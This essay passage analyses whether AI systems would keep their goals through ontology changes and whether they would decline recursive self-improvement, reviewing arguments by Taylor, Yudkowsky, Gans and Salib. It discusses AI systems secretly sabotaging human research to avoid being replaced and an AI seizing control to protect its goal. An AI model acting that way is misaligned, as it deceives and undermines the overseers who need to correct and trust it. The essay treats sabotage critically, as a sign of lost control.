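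The controller already needs a bridge hypothesis to connect its model to its observations, and here it also needs to connect the model to its goal. The second connection may be harder to get right, because evidence can correct a bad bridge hypothesis but not a bad translation of the goal. The two problems are still distinct, because the second can also arise for an agent that stands outside the world it acts on. Alexei, the video game player, could discover that the game contains nothing quite like the coins he set out to collect.

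### Dai's reply

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, replied to Taylor that the lack of a satisfying solution seemed to him "very weak evidence for the problem being actually unsolvable". He was not optimistic about the problem, and had argued in the discussion of Yudkowsky's email that people have no general ability to carry their values from one ontology to another, so researchers can't copy how people do it. But he did not see how anyone could rule out the existence of some general method.

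Taylor answered with the point about distortion, which is better evidence than the failure itself because it offers a reason why the search might be hopeless. But it is still not enough to support her argument. If several translations are equally reasonable, the designers can pick one and make it part of the goal. "More than a litre of liquid on the floor" is longer than "acid outside the tank", but it is just as fixed. However, the designers can do this only for changes they foresee. For the rest, the agent needs a general rule, and the goal it ends up with will depend on that rule and on other details of its design that nobody thought of as part of its goal. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants an AI to keep a particular goal, but it gives much less reason to think that the AI will have no lasting goal at all.

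### The 2026 exchange

In April 2026 a writer who posts as lumpenspace took the argument further in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. Lumpenspace accepts that intelligence does not lead to human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but argues that we shouldn't expect an AI which reflects on itself and keeps improving to remain tied to a crude goal left over from its training. Such an AI would have to keep reinterpreting "paperclip" as its understanding of physics improved, reject changes that would make its motives more adaptable, and go on caring about paperclips after learning that it does so by accident. Lumpenspace predicts that agents which value intelligence itself will do better, partly because they avoid these difficulties.

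Several readers objected that the orthogonality thesis does not deny this. One argued that even the strong form concerns what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch. It does not imply that every goal is equally likely to emerge from training or competition, a claim the reader called "trivially false". On this reading, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* and the thesis are compatible. Taylor replied that people often use the thesis to support claims about what AI systems will probably want, and that these claims need separate evidence. Both points seem right, because whether an agent is possible is a separate question from how likely it is to arise.

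Another reader questioned why an AI would care where its goal came from. People know that their values came from evolution, a process indifferent to those values, and they keep them anyway. The essay gives reasons to expect trouble for goals that are hard to translate or demanding to pursue, but it gives no reason for an agent to drop a goal because its origin was accidental.

The readers also disagreed about how much a change of ontology affects goals. One observed that physics students do not change their taste in art when they learn quantum mechanics. Another replied that losing belief in God can change a person's goals a great deal. The difference may be that few people define good art in terms of particles, whereas some define a good life in terms of what God wants. If so, a change of ontology mainly threatens goals that depend on the concepts it replaces.

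Researchers who worry about AI already agree that it is hard to keep a goal intact through such changes, and lumpenspace asked why they would expect a bad goal to be easier to preserve than a good one. It need not be easier, but designers need one particular goal to survive, while many others would be equally bad for people. For example, people would be no safer if an AI's goal drifted from making paperclips to making staples. The goal of becoming more intelligent is also hard to preserve, because an agent's concept of intelligence may change as much as its concept of a paperclip. As one reader noted, there are endless ways to become more intelligent.

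Taylor suggested a way reflection could weaken a fixed goal. If one simple part of a mind scores possible futures and the other parts grow far more capable, those other parts might develop drives of their own and learn to work around the scorer, as people work around the drives evolution gave them. She granted that a MIRI theorist could accept this and still expect the mind to settle on a lasting goal later.

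Yudkowsky told Tegmark something close to this in 2014. He did not expect a young AI to preserve its first values. He expected that some part of it would learn to reason about the consequences of changing its code, take control, and then protect whatever goal it had. An AI could therefore begin as a jumble of learned habits and end up with a fixed goal, without anyone having written a design for such an agent. Training can proceed without a definition of the agent, so researchers' failure to produce one is poor evidence about what training will produce.

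The one product of such a process that we know well is the human brain, which in Taylor's view does not separate into a part for beliefs and a part for values. Reading moral philosophy, for example, can change what people want. By contrast, no amount of calculation changed Deep Blue's aim. It had learned or built-in rules of thumb about the worth of a queen, but it would give up the queen for checkmate. It had the advantage that the pieces and rules of chess never changed.

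Taylor and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether the drift stops. Logical induction partly supports each of them. The probability a logical inductor assigns to any single sentence eventually settles, so its judgement of any one outcome would settle too, but nobody can tell when that has happened. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* proposes the more practical test of checking whether increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes of ontology. If they do, lumpenspace would count it as evidence for the other side.

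## Whether the difficulty makes self-improvement less likely

An agent that might lose its goal by changing its code has a reason to leave the code alone. Some people therefore expect less recursive self-improvement, the process in which an AI system helps to produce a better one, which then does the same. They may mean that an agent could never justify improving itself, because it cannot show that its successor deserves trust. The results on Vingean reflection mostly concern what an agent can justify. Or they may mean that an agent would choose not to improve itself, because the successor might become its enemy. The best-known arguments for expecting AI systems to hold back are of this second kind.

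### Good reasons that fall short of proof

The Löbian obstacle prevents the controller from proving in *F* that new code is safe if the new code relies on proofs in *F*. It does not follow that the controller has no good reason to install that code. Take the earlier choice between old code that scores 420 and new code that would score 500 if sound and −2,000 if faulty. If *p* is the probability that the new code is sound, installing it is the better choice when

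$$500p-2000(1-p)>420$$

which means when *p* is above 96.8%. That is a demanding standard, but the controller might meet it by running simulations, inspecting the code and checking how earlier rewrites turned out.

The missing proof does not lower *p*. The controller's general argument for trusting the new code fails at the same step whether the code is sound or faulty, so the failure is not evidence of a fault.

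An agent that may act only on proofs would have no good reason to change its code without a proof, but Fallenstein and Soares found that such an agent has just as much trouble justifying trust in its unchanged code. It can keep running that code only if its designers have made doing so the default, which needs no proof. With a different default, such as installing whatever scores best in a simulation, the same agent would rewrite itself constantly.

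An agent would also rarely improve itself if it thought a faulty successor would be extremely bad. If the loss in the example were a million points instead of 2,000, *p* would have to exceed 99.99%. An agent that judges every option by its worst possible outcome would refuse any successor that might be disastrous, unless keeping its old code could turn out equally badly.

Rice's theorem, cited in *Self-improvement races* on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, is another formal limit besides Löb's theorem. It implies that no procedure can determine for every program whether it pursues a given goal. An AI could still accept only changes it can prove correct, but an AI that also accepts changes that pass a test has more to choose from, so it can improve faster. The Darwin Gödel Machine already improves itself by testing.

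Failure at naturalized induction could even make rewrites more likely. AIXI has no hypothesis in which its own processor changes, and the ignorant agents that Everitt and colleagues describe are indifferent between keeping their goal and losing it. An agent has to understand, at least roughly, that it is a program with a goal before it can guard against losing that goal. Without this understanding, it might rewrite itself carelessly.

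### An economy with a paperclip maker

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans gave an early formal argument that an AI might choose not to become more powerful. In his model, a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one, and an AI whose goal is paperclips starts with no strength. If the AI could use resources to gain strength, and each gain brought in more resources than it used up, the AI would keep getting stronger until it owned everything.

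Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. Suppose the paperclip maker can trade for enough steel to make 1,000 paperclips. If it switches on a power-seeking AI, that AI will become stronger, take the steel and use it to gain more power. The paperclip maker would then make no paperclips, so it leaves the power-seeker off. It can safely switch on research AIs, because they stay weak, and they have the same reason not to switch on a power-seeker. Gans concludes that such a paperclip maker could not make people worse off, since it would get all its resources through voluntary trade.

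This result depends on the specialist having different interests from the AI that switches it on. Gans considers whether the paperclip maker could instruct the specialist to hand over what it seizes, but he replies that the specialist might never be sure it had enough power, so it would keep using steel to get more. He does not settle what happens if a single AI can both gain new abilities and commit itself to its original goal. A tiling agent is supposed to do both, and if one is possible, Gans's paperclip maker may still take everything.

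### Salib's argument

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, tries to reach a similar conclusion without Gans's assumptions. He posted a draft in 2023, and the legal publication Lawfare published the paper a year later. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, takes three premises from the usual argument that advanced AI threatens people:

- A very capable AI can have almost any goal.
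- Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to protect itself and gather resources.
- It is hard to align an AI, which here means making it pursue the goals its maker intends.

These premises apply whether the maker is a person or a machine. Salib imagines a paperclip-making AI that builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The new AI then starts dismantling the computer that the first one runs on.

Salib doubts that an AI would gain an advantage over people by copying into its successor the objective that engineers wrote to train it. If that objective rewards an AI for the paperclips it makes itself, a successor with its own copy would compete with it for steel. The AI could avoid this by having a single objective function score them both, but an AI may learn goals that differ from the objective it was trained on, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

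Suppose training rewarded the first AI for making paperclips, and it came to care about bending metal into paperclip shapes. Its successor, trained on the same objective, might discover that casting paperclips in moulds is faster and come to care about casting. The successor would score better on the training objective, but the first AI would regard it as a failure.

Salib cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an AI learned to open locked chests. Each chest needed a key, and during training there were always more chests than keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

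If an AI's learned goal is spread over billions of parameters, the AI cannot easily read the goal and so cannot deliberately pass it on. Salib concludes that an AI would find it roughly as hard as people do to align a more capable system.

Salib relies on this general difficulty of alignment, not on Löb's theorem or the lack of a theory of naturalized induction. Solving the Löbian obstacle would not help the AI that likes bending metal, because it cannot prove that a successor shares its goal unless it can state the goal. The subjects overlap, since an AI must have some model of itself to see the danger, and aligning a successor is part of what Demski and Garrabrant call robust delegation. But Salib's argument would still hold if logicians had found a perfect tiling agent, as long as engineers kept training systems whose goals nobody could read.

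### Which ability arrives first

According to Salib, whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning the result with its own goals. Six orders are possible.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Salib's initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves until it sees the risk, then pauses | Moderate |
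| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without pausing | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align the result | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

The ratings are not entirely consistent. In the last three rows, the AI can align a successor before it can build a better one, so it has no reason to pause once it learns to build one. Salib gives the first of these rows a low rating because the AI must solve both problems before it has improved itself, but the same is true of the other two.

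This matters little to his conclusion, because he considers the third row by far the most likely. He argues that before an AI can deliberately improve itself, it must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might pursue different ones, and it must also have advanced knowledge of machine learning. Aligning a capable AI is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build an unaligned capable AI than an aligned one. People fit this pattern, since most can understand why a powerful AI with the wrong goals would be dangerous, few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment.

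Salib also argues that some of the orders he rates as dangerous would be good news if they were likely. If aligning an AI turned out to be easier than improving one, people would probably succeed in aligning one soon, because they can already improve AI.

He therefore predicts that progress will level off when AI reaches roughly human level, "at least if the AIs have any say". He counts an AI as human-level if it can readily do every cognitive task about as well as an average person. The pause would give people a chance to solve alignment first, but they could waste it by pushing AI further themselves.

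This forecast has a gap. An average person understands the risk but cannot do advanced machine learning research. An AI at only that level would not face the choice Salib describes, because it could not yet improve itself. Progress could stop there only if people also stopped improving AI, or if AI systems stopped them.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is also evidence against the idea that an AI must see the risk before it can improve. Its agents read their test logs and edited their own code, and no step required them to consider whether a new version might have different goals. Salib anticipates cases like this and says that a system with no understanding of its goals is not improving itself in the sense he means, even if people use it to improve AI. This definition keeps his argument consistent, but it excludes a kind of improvement that already works and that he calls a serious danger.

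### Could AI systems resist together?

One AI's reluctance would make little difference if competition pushed the others ahead. Salib thinks AI systems might cooperate better than people because they could show each other their code, exact copies could predict each other's behavior, and there might be very few of them at first. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* also suggests that AI systems may differ from people in their ability or incentive to stop together.

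Salib goes further and suggests that AI systems might prevent people from building better ones by corrupting research data, inserting bugs, damaging hardware or producing false results. The systems would have an extra motive, since people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

Salib's suggestion that AIs could cooperate through shared code fits badly with the rest of his argument. He expects an AI to fear its successor because it cannot read a trained system's goals, but then the same AI could not easily read another AI's intentions in its code either. He acknowledges that this might be a hard problem. The prospect of sabotage is also an odd reason to feel reassured, because AI systems that secretly ruined their makers' research would already be out of control, whatever their reasons.

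### Improvement without a rival

An AI could improve itself without designing a new mind, for example by learning more about the world, running more copies of itself, buying faster processors or building narrow tools that have no goals of their own. Readers of Salib's draft argued that such changes could take an AI well beyond human level without much risk to its goals.

Salib replies that copies may compete if each cares only about its own results, and that large groups often behave in ways none of their members wanted. Building faster hardware might require a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice. An AI that ran much faster might also come to want different things, because the world would seem slow to it.

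These replies show that such improvements carry some risk, but not that an AI would refuse them. The controller's goal is for good parts to leave the loading dock, whichever computer arranges it, so a second copy would help achieve that goal. One reader suggested that an AI could delete each copy when its task was done, before its goals had time to change. In discussion, Salib accepted that some improvements carry less risk, and said that his argument concerns those that could plausibly change an AI's goals in unplanned ways. He expects the safer ones to bring smaller gains. But small gains can compound. Three safe changes that each double an AI's output multiply it by eight, and the AI could use some of that extra capacity to work out how to make a riskier change safely.

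*What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes AI researchers that build other, better AIs from a single AI that changes its own design while keeping its memories and goals. On this view, only a separate successor could be misaligned. But this assumes that the rewrite preserves the AI's goals, and the AI needs to know whether it does. Salib, posting on the Alignment Forum as petersalib, points out that an AI that lost its goals in a rewrite would not want to change back. Rewriting itself instead of building a successor therefore does not remove the AI's risk of misalignment.

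### Solving the problem first

An AI could improve in small steps rather than leap to a vastly superior successor. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that the first AI systems able to build successors might use the training methods people used on them to build one that is slightly more capable and that they can still trust. This lowers the risk at each step, but the risks add up over many steps, as they do in Yudkowsky's argument against relying on tests. Whether the AI would accept the total risk depends on how much it stands to gain.

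Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently advanced AI to solve alignment for its own goals. In a 2023 debate with the programmer George Hotz, he allowed that AI systems might be too weak to rewrite themselves yet still have a motive to work on the problem, but he thought this unlikely. Salib agrees that an AI would improve itself once it had a solution, so they disagree mainly about how long it would wait. The solution would not make the AI share people's goals.

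Some of Salib's readers worried that the AIs with the least reason to delay self-improvement might be the worst for people. A simple goal like making paperclips may be easier to preserve than a complicated one like looking after people, so a paperclip maximiser could improve itself while a kinder AI was still being careful. This is plausible if an AI can write its goal down. It is less clear for trained systems, whose goals might be hard to read even if they were simple.

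### Competition and indifference

A cautious AI has to weigh the risk of changing against the risk of staying as it is. If the new code has a 90% chance of being sound, the controller would normally keep its old code, because the expected value of the rewrite is only 250, compared with 420 for keeping the old code. But suppose a rival AI might take over the factory, an outcome also worth −2,000, and the controller can prevent this only by installing the new code. If the chance of a takeover is above about 7%, the rewrite becomes the better choice.

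CLR compares this to an arms race in which every competitor takes risks to get ahead and they may end up with a result none of them wanted. Countries might prefer a rival's victory to an uncontrolled AI, since most people's values are fairly similar. AI systems could have far less in common with each other, so they would lose less by risking a rewrite. But they might also negotiate better than countries do, as Salib hopes.

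Some AIs may not care what their successors want. In the discussion of *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* (KvmanThinking, 2025), a commenter imagined 100 AI agents, 99 of which refuse to build a more capable successor. The remaining agent builds it, either because it does not care about the successor's goals or because it wrongly thinks they match its own. For Salib's plateau to last, the cautious agents would have to stop every agent like this one.

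KvmanThinking replied that an agent with any goal would want its successor to pursue that goal. This follows if the agent has a lasting goal for the world, but other commenters doubted that systems capable of building successors must have one. One of them gave the example of a present-day AI agent asked to speed up graphics-chip code. The agent will probably reorder calculations and write tests, and it is very unlikely to ask whether the code will help train a competitor.

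Salib's conclusion would also be only partly reassuring, for a reason raised in KvmanThinking's original question. If an AI needs a great deal of intelligence to preserve its goals through self-improvement, one able to do it might already be able to take over the world. An AI could therefore decline to improve itself and still be dangerous.

### What would test the forecast

The most practical objection is that people, not AI systems, now decide which successors to build. Young, a reader of Salib's draft, thought that self-improving AI was more likely to come from human designers. Salib's forecast allows for this because it applies only if AI systems have a say, but that condition also makes it hard to test. People could drive continued progress even if the forecast were right, and a plateau could result from a shortage of chips or a company's decision to delay its next model.

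A fair test would need AI systems that could build a better successor, understood what they were building and were free to decline. Researchers could give the same system two equally difficult tasks, such as improving a weather-forecasting program and improving the training method for its own replacement. If Salib's argument is right, the system would put less effort into the second task, at least while it had no way to pass on its goals. The difference should shrink if researchers then gave it a reliable way to do so, whereas a system that had only learned a rule against helping to build AI would probably keep refusing. Comparing results on matched tasks could also reveal hidden sabotage, which might otherwise look like a lack of ability.

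Events up to late 2026 do not provide such a test. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help doubled between March and October, with no sign of a plateau. But OpenAI's staff assigned the tasks, and people decide whether to train the next model. The agents' results were also very uneven, so it is doubtful that they had reached human level as Salib defines it.

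Their work on AI research is still some evidence against his view. He reported that GPT-4, a much earlier model, could already explain why a more capable AI might threaten an existing one. If understanding that argument were enough to make an AI hold back, later models should be somewhat reluctant to help build their successors. Many are not, probably because a model can explain the argument without having a lasting goal that a successor could threaten.
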